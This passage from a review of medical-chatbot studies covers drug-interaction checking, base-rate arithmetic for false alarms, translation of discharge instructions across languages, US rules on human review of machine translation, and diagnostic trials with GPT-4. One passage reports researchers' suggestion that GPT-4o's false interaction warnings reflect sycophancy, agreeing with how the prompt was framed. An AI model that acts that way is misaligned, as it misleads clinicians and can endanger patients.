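| X (avoid) | 21 | 3% |

UpToDate also rated the interaction as serious in 80 cases, or 11% of the warnings. In the 262 grade C cases, both systems identified an interaction but rated its importance differently. GPT-5 found 59 of the interactions that UpToDate graded D and missed 25, so its sensitivity for that grade was about 70%. Sensitivity is the share of true problems that a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. The paper does not report how many grade X interactions GPT-5 missed.

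The sensitivity of 69.8% and specificity of 52.4% in the abstract measure whether GPT-5 chose the same rating as UpToDate, not whether it detected an interaction. Ceylan and colleagues calculated them only for the 84 patients in whom UpToDate had found a serious interaction, counting a D rating as positive and an X rating as negative. The paper also appears to have swapped the labels for sensitivity and positive predictive value. UpToDate gave a D rating in 54 patients and GPT-5 agreed on 44 of them, which makes the sensitivity 81.5%, but the paper reports this figure as the positive predictive value.

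Two more figures conflict. The paper gives the median number of UpToDate interactions per patient as zero, which would mean that at least half of the patients had none, but reports that only 17 of the 101 had no serious interaction. The table of warnings is the most usable part of the study. It supports the modest conclusion that GPT-5, given only a list of medicines and this prompt, warned far more often than a standard checker but still missed some interactions that the checker caught.

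### Forty anaesthetic cases

The same model did much better in *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety* (Lee, Simon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 40 written cases of patients about to have surgery, most of them elderly, each with a short list of medicines such as sertraline and fentanyl. OpenEvidence, the medical reference chatbot, generated the cases and an anaesthesiologist checked them. On 5 October 2025 the researchers put each case to the free version of ChatGPT twice, from two new accounts, and compared the answers with Lexicomp. They counted grades C, D and X as clinically significant.

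ChatGPT's answer was complete in 39 of 40 cases the first time and 37 of 40 the second, for an overall sensitivity of 95%. In one of the four partial answers, ChatGPT identified the interaction between escitalopram, an antidepressant, and the stomach medicine omeprazole, but left out Lexicomp's advice on what to do about it. In the other three, it left out propofol's possible effect on heart rhythm, the added drop in blood pressure from taking duloxetine with morphine, and the way fluoxetine slows the breakdown of methadone. The last omission could matter most, because methadone can build up and suppress breathing.

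ChatGPT gave a complete answer both times in 36 of the 40 cases and only once in the other four. One of those four was methadone with fluoxetine, so a doctor who asked about it once might have received an incomplete answer. The published confidence interval (88% to 99%) is also too narrow, because the 80 answers come from only 40 cases.

Lee and colleagues included no cases without an interaction, so they could not calculate specificity. A chatbot that warned about every combination could have scored just as well. The task was also easier because the lists were short (two medicines form one pair, while eight form 28) and the prompt drew attention to the anaesthetic and the patient's regular medicine. A result of 95% on these cases is compatible with about 70% on the lists from Bursa.

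### Longer lists and smaller models

*Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) deliberately varied the difficulty of its test. The researchers took 750 scenarios with grades from Lexidrug, had three clinical pharmacists review them, and divided them equally among three tasks. They asked GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B each question nine times. These models are small or old by current standards.

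| Task | Right by guessing | GPT-4o-mini | MedGemma-27B | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a proposed grade for a pair is correct | 50% | 61% | 50% | 60% |
| Say which of two medicines interacts with a third | 50% | 87% | 85% | 82% |
| Find the interacting pair among four to six medicines | 7–17% | 71% | 80% | 69% |

The models were much better at recognizing an interaction than at grading it. MedGemma did no better than chance at grading, and the models judged a grade correctly all nine times on only 31% to 43% of the questions. This is a serious weakness for pharmacists, because the grade separates a combination to avoid from one to monitor.

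In the longer lists, the models missed 20% to 26% of the grade X pairs according to the results table, but 24% to 30% according to the discussion. The missed interactions included enoxaparin with alteplase, which can cause severe bleeding, and the antibiotic co-trimoxazole with spironolactone, which can raise potassium to a dangerous level. Every scenario in the second and third tasks contained an interaction, so these tasks also could not test for false alarms.

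Blotske and colleagues contrast these scores with the "100% performance" of rules-based software. That comparison is partly circular because the correct answers came from Lexidrug, a database that would always score 100% against its own answers.

### Web search, formulations and prescriptions

In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o checked drug interactions better when it could search the web. In the summer of 2025, they wrote 83 lists of three to six medicines, of which 59 contained one interaction according to Lexicomp and 24 contained none. They gave the model each list five times without web access and five times with a single search allowed.

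The average share of correct answers rose from 54.7% to 69.2% with the search. Among the 59 lists with an interaction, the number that GPT-4o got right all five times rose from 18 to 43. Among the 24 lists without one, it fell from 15 to 2. Henry and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason for the drop, since the prompt began by asking whether an interaction was present. The search results may also have contributed, because people write web pages about drug pairs mainly to warn about them.

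The overall improvement depends on what share of the lists contain an interaction. In this test, 71% did. If only 20% had, and GPT-4o's accuracy within each group had stayed the same, it would have got 56% of the lists right every time without the search and 21% with it. On these figures, the search helps only if more than about 56% of the lists contain an interaction. That may be the case for a doctor who asks about combinations that already look suspicious, but it probably isn't for one who routinely pastes in every patient's list.

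The other two experiments in the same paper dealt with simpler facts. When asked for every strength and form in which 290 medicines are sold in the United States, GPT-4o gave a complete and correct list for 138 of them (48%). It left out 358 existing products and listed 330 that don't exist. It averaged 0.8 errors per medicine for those with fewer than five formulations and 6.1 for those with more than ten.

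The researchers also showed GPT-4o five examples and asked it to write a prescription line for each of 38 medicines, with the dose, route and frequency. Six lines contained a drug error. For diltiazem, the model wrote 60 mg twice a day, which would suit the 12-hour extended-release form, but it had named the ordinary tablet, which needs four doses a day. It also prescribed bupropion as a 150 mg immediate-release tablet, a strength that does not exist in that form. When poor abbreviations were also counted as errors, 25 of the 38 lines (66%) were error-free. One of these abbreviations, "QIDAC", would mean taking a medicine with each of four daily meals.

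These mistakes look plausible because each number is a real dose of some version of the medicine. A pharmacist's ordering software would have caught several of them by rejecting products not in its catalogue.

### A worked example: 1,000 pairs of medicines

The number of warnings a pharmacist sees, and the share of them that are real, depend on how common serious interactions are as well as on sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a pharmacist checks 1,000 pairs of medicines, of which 50 interact seriously. If each patient takes eight medicines, those pairs come from about 36 patients.

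For the chatbot's accuracy, take the figures from Tayeb, Barausse and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons*. They tested five LLMs on 500 standardized oral-surgery cases against the consensus of experienced surgeons. ChatGPT-5 had the highest sensitivity, 98.0%, with a specificity of 56.7%. The rest is arithmetic:

- serious interactions found: 50 × 0.98 = 49
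- serious interactions missed: 50 − 49 = 1
- false alarms: 950 × (1 − 0.567) = 411
- total warnings: 49 + 411 = 460

About one warning in nine is real. At a minute each, the pharmacist needs seven hours and forty minutes to check the warnings, and spends nearly seven of those hours on false alarms. The one missed interaction is among the other 540 pairs, which nobody has a reason to check.

Accuracy, the share of all pairs that the chatbot classifies correctly, is misleading here. The chatbot scores 59%, while a program that labeled every pair safe would score 95% and miss all 50 interactions.

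This example probably overstates the number of false alarms, because Tayeb and colleagues measured specificity per case. A case can contain several pairs of medicines, and one needless warning makes the whole case count as a false alarm, so specificity per pair should be higher. Based on the average number of medicines and its spread, the 101 patients in the Bursa data had roughly 3,350 pairs between them. GPT-5 gave 646 warnings about pairs that UpToDate did not grade D or X, which is about one in five such pairs, or a specificity of about 80% per pair.

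In *Generative AI Platforms in Predicting Drug Interactions*, Apriansah, Kristin and colleagues asked three free chatbots about 212 single pairs, each made up of digoxin or warfarin and one other medicine. They compared the answers with Lexidrug, counting moderate and major interactions as positive. The table applies all these results to the same 1,000 pairs and adds an invented chatbot with a much higher specificity.

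| Source of the figures | Sensitivity / specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms | Warnings per serious interaction found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5, oral surgery (Tayeb and colleagues) | 98% / 57% | 49 | 1 | 411 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5, intensive care (estimate from Ceylan and colleagues) | 70% / 80% | 35 | 15 | 190 | 6.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o mini, single pairs (Apriansah and colleagues) | 70% / 71% | 35 | 15 | 271 | 8.7 |
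| Gemini, single pairs (Apriansah and colleagues) | 89% / 43% | 44 | 6 | 543 | 13.3 |
| Invented chatbot | 98% / 96% | 49 | 1 | 38 | 1.8 |

In the test by Apriansah and colleagues, 81% of ChatGPT-4o mini's warnings were correct, compared with only 11% in this example. The chatbot is the same, but 135 of the 212 pairs in the test interacted, compared with only 50 of 1,000 here. Researchers who choose medicines known for their interactions will nearly always report a higher percentage of correct warnings than a pharmacist would see on a ward.

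The rows also show why a single ranking of chatbots is of little use. Gemini missed fewer interactions than ChatGPT-4o mini but raised twice as many false alarms. A pharmacist with time to check every warning might prefer Gemini, but a busy one might stop reading its warnings.

### Disagreement among databases and alert fatigue

All of these calculations assume that the reference database is correct. Databases differ in which drugs they cover, how they weigh evidence and how they separate moderate from major interactions, so a chatbot's score can depend on which database is used. Apriansah and colleagues describe a 2023 comparison in which Al-Ashwal and colleagues paired five drugs with 51 common medicines and scored chatbots' answers on the 255 pairs against two databases. Against Micromedex, ChatGPT-3.5 had the highest sensitivity, at 91%, and Bing AI had 87%. Against Drugs.com, Bing AI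 had the highest, at 89%, and ChatGPT-3.5 had 82%.

Public research datasets can be worse. According to Blotske and colleagues, nobody had checked the clinical relevance of the DDI Corpus, a collection of more than 5,000 drug interactions that developers have used to train and test LLMs. It labels aspirin taken with other anti-inflammatory painkillers as "no relation" in one place and as needing advice in another. It also lists warfarin and Coumadin as unrelated, although Coumadin is a brand of warfarin and a patient on both would be taking a double dose.

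Some of the "false alarms" in Bursa may have been defensible. The researchers did not count deliberate combinations, such as two or three blood-pressure drugs or epilepsy drugs together, as interactions, but the prompt did not tell GPT-5 to leave them out. If GPT-5 warned that two blood-pressure drugs might lower the pressure too far, the warning could have been counted as a false alarm even though it was true. It would still have been useless to a doctor who had prescribed both drugs for their combined effect. Ceylan and colleagues call UpToDate a comparator, not a gold standard, and recommend that future studies use expert panels or several databases.

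Nearly all the recent tests rely on one family of products for their reference answers. Lee, Blotske, Henry, Apriansah and their colleagues used Lexicomp or Lexidrug, Ceylan and colleagues used UpToDate's checker, and Tayeb and colleagues used a severity scale based on Lexicomp. A chatbot that reproduced Lexicomp's judgements exactly, including its errors, would score perfectly in most of these tests.

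Perfect agreement would not guarantee a patient's safety either. The Bursa study gave GPT-5 no doses, body weights or kidney results, and recorded no outcomes, so it cannot show whether any of the 726 warnings would have prevented harm. Co-trimoxazole with spironolactone is much more dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys than for a healthy one, but the database gives the combination the same grade for both.

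Ordinary checkers already give too many warnings, especially in intensive care. Clinicians who see many unimportant alerts begin to dismiss them without reading them (alert fatigue) and may dismiss an important one. A chatbot that gives six times as many warnings as UpToDate is therefore hard to justify as an extra safety check. The Bursa researchers asked GPT-5 to report only serious interactions, which should have limited the number of warnings. It graded 88% of its warnings D and the rest X.

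Evidence is mixed on whether a different prompt helps. *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence* describes a test of chatbots on clinical pharmacology questions in which prompting techniques made no significant difference, but it also cites research from other areas of medicine in which such techniques improved accuracy.

### OpenEvidence and other medical reference chatbots

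There is much less evidence on products made for clinicians. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes a PubMed search that found only two studies of OpenEvidence's accuracy on drug information.

Ipema and colleagues asked five chatbots 30 questions that drug-information pharmacists had already answered. Three pharmacists scored the answers out of 25 for completeness, accuracy, evidence, appropriateness and relevance. OpenEvidence had the highest average score among the chatbots, at 17.8, and ChatGPT scored 15.7. The drug-information pharmacists' answers scored significantly higher than those of every chatbot.

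In the second, Surbaugh and Moeller asked the chatbots about long-acting antipsychotic injections, including what to do when a patient has missed one. The answer depends on the product and on how late the dose is, and most of the chatbots' errors were on the missed-dose questions. OpenEvidence answered 95% of the questions correctly, with one wrong answer, and ChatGPT answered 40% correctly. This implies about 20 questions, of which OpenEvidence got roughly 19 right and ChatGPT roughly 8. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the test covered a narrow subject in which a search can find a document containing the right answer.

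As Pharmacy Times describes them, neither study gives a sensitivity or specificity for interactions. The results suggest that searching the medical literature helps with questions that have a published answer. They do not show whether OpenEvidence reports interactions that do not exist, as GPT-4o did with web search.

### What has changed since 2023

Early results were poor. In 2023 researchers at Long Island University judged only 10 of ChatGPT's 39 answers to drug-information questions satisfactory. In one answer, ChatGPT missed the interaction between Paxlovid, a COVID-19 antiviral, and verapamil, a blood-pressure drug. Combining them can lower blood pressure too far.

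Results from other early tests varied widely, partly because some used well-known drug pairs and others used patients' full medication lists. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which ChatGPT identified 39 of 40 common interactions. They also cite one using hospital patients' data, in which ChatGPT-3.5 had a sensitivity of 6% to 16% and a specificity above 95%. Ceylan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which ChatGPT found 80 interactions where conventional checkers found 280. By comparison, GPT-5 in Bursa missed fewer interactions and gave far more warnings. The hospitals, databases and prompts differed, so the newer model may explain only part of the difference.

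Later models also do very well on direct questions. On 1 April 2026, Isleyen and Aydemir put 36 pharmacology questions about oral surgery to ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet (*Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, 2026). Claude averaged 14.8 out of 15 points per question, Gemini 14.2 and ChatGPT 12.9. About half of the points ChatGPT lost were on the open questions, which made up a third of the test. On the multiple-choice and true/false questions, it lost points mainly for its explanations and almost none for its answers. The researchers wrote the questions and marked the answers, without being told which model had produced them. Because the scores were so close to the maximum, the test can't show much about what the models still get wrong.

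Chatbots can miss drug interactions when nobody asks about them. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tests six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in conversations designed to reproduce known mistakes. None of them addressed the interaction between carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, and hormonal contraception, which carbamazepine makes less effective. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the item on systematically screening for interactions. Because the cases were chosen for their difficulty, these failures are weak evidence of how often models fail in general. But they resemble the situation of a doctor who asks a chatbot about muscle pain and assumes it would mention any drug interaction.

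Brand names are another weak point, because the chatbot has to work out what a product contains before it can check anything. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found 25 British patients for whom an LLM system reasoned sensibly but had its facts wrong. In three of these cases it misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, once as the blood thinner clopidogrel, once as a calcium channel blocker and once as an opioid. For 11 patients it applied thresholds that contradicted British guidelines. It also treated creams and other topical products as though they carried the same risks as tablets.

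The evaluators point out that an automatic look-up in an official medicines dictionary could correct errors like the one about Monomil XL. However, factual errors made up only 14% of the system's failures. They argue that most medical AI errors come from faulty reasoning, which a dictionary would not fix.

The brand-name problem persists in 2026 models. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tests how well GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark 1.2 and Claude Opus 5 read images of Indian outpatient prescriptions. Each model invented between 446 and 600 details about medicines over roughly 600 runs. Most were generic names, which the prescriptions do not print and the model has to infer from the brand. A doctor who photographs a prescription and asks about interactions could therefore get a correct answer about a medicine the patient does not take. The mistake is easy to catch if the chatbot lists the active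 ingredients it has assumed and the doctor compares them with the box.

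## Accuracy tests: translation for patients

The junior doctor in the opening case can't read the Somali discharge instructions he asked his chatbot for. The risk of handing them over depends mainly on the language. In recent tests, machine translations into Spanish were about as safe as professional ones, but nine out of ten passages that one system translated into Somali contained errors that could affect care.

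Translators work on written text, such as discharge instructions, medicine labels and consent forms, and can correct the translation before the patient sees it. Interpreters work on speech during a conversation. A chatbot translates in its text window and interprets in voice mode, where the user speaks and the program answers aloud.

### The wait for a professional

Professional linguists took an average of 16.8 minutes to translate a discharge text of about 75 words, according to Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*. At that speed, a typical 243-word set of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital would take about 55 minutes. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) report in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*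 that hospitals can sometimes get a translation within 90 to 120 minutes but more often wait several days. Most of the usual wait must therefore come from ordering and queueing, which a chatbot avoids.

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in their preferred language. Interpreters are also scarce, especially in rural hospitals and community clinics and for the languages of small immigrant groups.

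### Written translation, language by language

Brewster and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, translate 20 discharge instructions into six languages. Doctors at a children's hospital had written the instructions for real patients. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated these translations and professional ones from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had produced them. For overall quality, GPT-4o's Armenian translations averaged 2.4 and the professional ones 3.6. In Somali, evaluators preferred GPT-4o's version 14% of the time and the professional's 43% of the time. In Spanish and Bengali, GPT-4o's ratings were similar to the professionals'.

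Machine translation was already more accurate in some languages than in others before chatbots. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), volunteers found 6% of the Spanish translations inaccurate, compared with 45% of the Armenian ones. Part of the difference is that developers have far more Spanish text to train on. But GPT-4o did well in Bengali, which also has relatively little digital text, while raters generally scored its Chinese and Arabic translations below those of professionals. A hospital therefore has to test each language separately.

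Martos and colleagues measured how many errors could affect care. They split 34 real discharge instructions into 148 sections, and professional translators graded each section without knowing its source. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could delay or impair care, or harm the patient.

| Language | Sections with such an error: machine | Sections: professional | Whole instructions with such an error: machine | Whole instructions: professional |
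|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The machine was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a program built only for translation, so the 92% error rate does not apply to ChatGPT. The hospital chose it over an LLM partly because its informatics leaders worried about hallucinations. About a third of the professionals' Somali instructions also contained an error that could affect care. In Spanish, eight of the machine's instructions contained such an error, compared with four of the professionals', but a sample of 34 is too small to tell whether the difference is real.

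An LLM might have done better. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight medical interpreters rated translations of 40 excerpts from hospital consultations. GPT-4o's median accuracy score was 5 out of 5, and Google Translate's was 2. However, the researchers told GPT-4o who was speaking and in which kind of clinic, and one of them chose the excerpts.

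LLMs don't always have that advantage in languages with less text. An earlier study by Brewster's group, *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (2024), found potentially clinically significant errors in 33% of ChatGPT's Haitian Creole translations, 23% of Google Translate's and 8% of professional translators'. The gap between LLM and human translations was narrower in *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), a study of Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Human translations averaged 4.53 out of 5 for medical accuracy and LLM translations 4.18.

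Results for widely written languages are more reassuring. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues report in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got at least 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian. The researchers put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, reviewers flagged only one of Claude Sonnet's translations for further review, because of regional differences in Spanish vocabulary.

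Wu and colleagues had professional translators grade machine translations of four emergency-department instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. The translators found potentially harmful errors in the translations by Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate but none in ChatGPT-4's. The study used only four texts and one translator per language, so this is weak evidence that ChatGPT-4's translations are safe. Its Albanian instructions for a pregnant woman with bleeding left the word "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate", and nobody classed this omission as harmful.

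### A missing line in an asthma plan

Martos and colleagues give an example from an asthma plan, which uses coloured zones to show a family what to do as symptoms get worse. The English text for the yellow zone reads "I do not feel good", followed by an instruction to take the rescue medicines and the listed controller medicines to keep from getting worse. The translation kept the first sentence but left out the instruction. It received the worst possible score, "harms patient". The researchers don't specify the language, or whether the machine or a professional made the mistake.

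Suppose a boy starts wheezing and his mother checks the plan. The yellow zone describes his symptoms but has no instruction under it. She has a rescue inhaler that could open his airways within minutes, but the plan gives her no reason to use it yet. She will probably watch him and wait, perhaps until he needs an ambulance. The remaining sentence is correct and well formed, so she has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

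### Who can check a translation

A doctor who can't read a translation can check only its length and layout, so warning him about automation bias doesn't help. He can use the translation or discard it, but he can't correct it. A policy that "a human reviews every translation" therefore protects patients only if the human knows the language.

A reviewer who knows the target language can help a great deal. Brewster and colleagues also had professional linguists correct GPT-4o's drafts, which took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for ordinary professional translation. Raters judged the overall quality of the corrected drafts equal to or better than that of ordinary professional translations in all six languages. Correction raised the average rating for Armenian from 2.4 to 3.9.

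The Somali results suggest that qualified reviewers can also rely too much on a draft. Linguists spent only 3.9 minutes correcting each Somali text, compared with 11.2 minutes for Armenian, although GPT-4o's drafts had scored poorly in both languages. The corrected Somali texts still scored below the professional ones for fluency and for how much information they preserved. The linguists may have accepted passages they should have rewritten, or they may simply have been fast editors who missed a few problems.

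How well a translation reads is a poor guide to its accuracy, even for people who know the language. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* cites an evaluation of 400 GPT-4o translations, which generally scored well for readability but included potentially harmful errors. Patients can't be counted on to notice such problems. In *Comprehension of medication-related information translated from Japanese to Southeast Asian Languages*, Ako, Sugawara and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people Google translations of information about three medicines. The Indonesian speakers reported that the information was easy to understand, yet they tended to choose more wrong answers than the other groups about two of the medicines. The questions were also translated with Google Translate, so some people may have misunderstood the questions rather than the information.

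### Back-translation

A doctor can check the Somali text by back-translation, which means having it translated back into English and comparing the result with the original. The doctor should use a new conversation or a different chatbot, because in the same conversation the chatbot still has access to the English original and may copy it.

Back-translation would have exposed the gap in the asthma plan, and it also catches some reversals of meaning. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) had professional translators put spoken translations back into English. "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning". A patient who heard that might skip a medicine she should take daily.

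In 2023 Mehandru and colleagues studied how physicians judge machine translations with different kinds of help. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) reports that automatic quality scores generally improved physicians' reliance on the translations but missed the most clinically severe errors. Back-translation identified critical errors, according to the title of the 2023 paper as listed in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025).

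It does miss several kinds of error:

- **Words left in English.** Google Translate left "PCP" (primary care physician) in English in Wu and colleagues' Albanian and Portuguese instructions. It would come back as "PCP" and look correct, but the patient wouldn't know which doctor to call.
- **Mistakes that the return trip repairs.** "Once" means eleven in Spanish. If a Spanish label keeps the English word in "take once a day", an LLM may turn it back into the sensible English phrase, while a Spanish reader sees an eleven.
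- **Wording that the patient would not understand.** A stiff, word-for-word translation can return to English perfectly.

The last problem affects the main test of newer models. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 patient leaflets into eight languages and back. A program scored how closely each result matched the original's meaning, with 1 as the top score. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Spanish 0.954, which suggests that the gap between them has closed.

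But no human rated those translations. Professional translations of the leaflets scored only 0.92 to 0.94 when back-translated, while Claude's scored 0.987. Either Claude is now much better than professional translators or the score partly rewards staying close to the English wording. Languages with little digital text scored lower than widely written ones on a separate measure, similarity to the professional translation (0.837 against 0.879). The leaflets, which covered cancer and vaccines, were also more polished than instructions a tired doctor types at night. The models have probably improved since GPT-4o, but this test can't show whether their Somali translations are safe, because Somali was not among the eight languages.

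Back-translation can also raise false alarms, since the error may occur in the translation back into English. It is most useful for short sentences with one instruction each, which a doctor can compare line by line.

### Live interpreting

Neither of the two recent tests of live interpreting used the voice modes of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Feinberg and colleagues took 14 passages from recordings of real consultations, including the hesitations. In early 2026 an investigator read them into the Google Translate app, which translated them aloud into six languages. Trained interpreters translated the same passages from the recordings. A clinician who did not know which translations came from the app judged 28 of the app's 84 translations (33%) clinically wrong and 4 of the interpreters' (5%).

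The app made clinical errors in two of 14 passages in Spanish, two in Vietnamese, seven in Swahili and eight in Burmese. The passages averaged 79 words, and a doctor who paused after every sentence might get better results. But the investigator read from a script, which is easier to transcribe than several people talking in a noisy ward.

Spanish interpreting also did well in *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a Houston university's test of an interpreting app it had built. Bilingual clinicians listened to scripted ear, nose and throat consultations and gave the app 4.70 out of 5 for preserving meaning, compared with 4.82 for certified interpreters. The gap in fluency was much larger, with 3.72 for the app and 4.86 for the interpreters. Scripts leave out the interruptions and half-finished sentences of a real appointment, so these scores are probably close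 to the best the app can do.

A spoken mistake is harder to catch than a written one because nobody can reread it. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live machine interpreting in which health professionals felt they had achieved their goal in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%.

### The American rule on human review

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set out what this means for language in a 2024 rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*. Under 45 CFR 92.201, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

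- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to the eCFR, the official online code. It clearly covers discharge instructions about medicines and consent forms, though none of these tests measured accuracy on consent forms. The same section requires providers to offer a qualified interpreter for conversations whenever the law calls for interpretation, so a chatbot's voice mode is not enough.

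A colleague who speaks some Somali may not count as qualified. HHS's civil rights office warned in a later letter that staff who merely describe themselves as proficient do not meet the standard, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. The office also asks for review of critical machine translations "as soon as practicable". It is unclear whether that wording allows a doctor to hand over a draft at night and have a translator check it in the morning. Mondaq's *AI in healthcare translation and interpretive services* calls the federal framework ambiguous and adds that some states have their own disclosure and review rules.

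Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that HHS justified requiring human review by citing studies with error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". The newer evidence for Spanish no longer fits that description. But the rule treats all languages the same, and the case for human review is still strong for Somali.

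### When there is no interpreter

These tests mostly compare machine translation with professional translation. Late at night, the alternative is often a relative who speaks some English, or instructions in English that nobody at home can read. Research cited by Feinberg and colleagues shows that relatives and other untrained interpreters make more clinically significant errors than professionals do. None of the tests compared a chatbot with a relative or with untranslated instructions, which is the comparison that matters most to a doctor working at that hour.

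A chatbot's draft translation is very likely better than an English sheet for a Spanish-speaking family, and a translator can correct it later. It could be worse than the English sheet for a Somali-speaking family, who would know they need help with a page of English but may follow a page in Somali, including its mistakes.

In the opening case, the only urgent message is that the woman must not take simvastatin while she is on clarithromycin. If the doctor can reach an interpreter by telephone, he can explain this in a few minutes. If he can't, he can show her and her family the simvastatin box, explain through whoever speaks the best English, and ask them to repeat the instruction. The full written instructions can go to a professional translator in the morning.

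## Trials of diagnosis with and without a chatbot

A chatbot that scores well in accuracy tests, where researchers ask the questions, may still do little for a doctor, who has to decide what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Randomized trials measure how much a chatbot helps by giving some doctors a chatbot and others only their usual references, then marking both groups' answers to the same vignettes (written patient cases).

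Later trials respond to *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 50 American doctors, about half of them still in specialist training, had one hour to work through up to six vignettes. Everyone could use references such as UpToDate and Google, and half the doctors also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the doctors with GPT-4 were 2 points ahead. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 may have raised scores modestly, made no difference or lowered them slightly.

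The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the six cases alone, three times each, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. It scored 92%, 16 points above the doctors who worked without it. With only 18 answers from GPT-4, the interval around that gap is wide (2 to 30 points). Adam Rodman, who helped design the study, had expected chatbots to help doctors and said he was "shocked", according to The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024).

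### What the score measures

These percentages are not the share of patients whom the doctors diagnosed correctly. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Two doctors marked each answer without knowing which group it came from. The rubric has 19 points, according to Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), who reused it in *From tool to teammate*:

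| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 6 |
| Most likely diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

A doctor earns 2 points for naming the right disease and up to 12 for listing the evidence. One who gets every diagnosis and next step right but only half the evidence points scores 13 out of 19, or 68%. Goh and colleagues wanted to measure careful reasoning, which the rubric rewards, but it also rewards writing everything down. GPT-4 can fill in a complete list in seconds, while a doctor with about nine minutes per case may leave out findings that seem obvious.

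The result for the final diagnosis alone favoured the chatbot more. The odds of an answer that was at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, though the interval (0.9 to 4.0) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The vignettes described real patients and came from an unpublished set, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers also removed giveaway terms. For instance, they replaced "livedo reticularis", which points to a short list of diseases, with a description of a purple, red, lacy rash.

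### Management decisions and trained doctors

Decisions about a patient's care often have no single right answer. If a scan happens to show a 2 cm lump in the lung, an immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to return, while repeat scans may suit one with a limited life expectancy. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) tested such decisions in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, using 92 doctors and five vignettes that revealed information in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

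The doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case and wrote longer answers. Their scores were 5.4 points higher than the other group's after adjusting for the extra time, and 3.7 points higher after adjusting for length. Length matters because this rubric gave points for correct statements and did not deduct any for wrong ones. In a separate analysis, raters judged the likelihood of harm to be medium or high in similar shares of answers, 12.7% with GPT-4 and 14.3% without it.

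This trial included some diagnostic questions, on which doctors with GPT-4 scored 12 points higher. It began within a day of the first trial and used the same model, so the first trial's result can't mean that GPT-4 was no help with diagnosis. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that the results may differ because of the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way doctors used the model.

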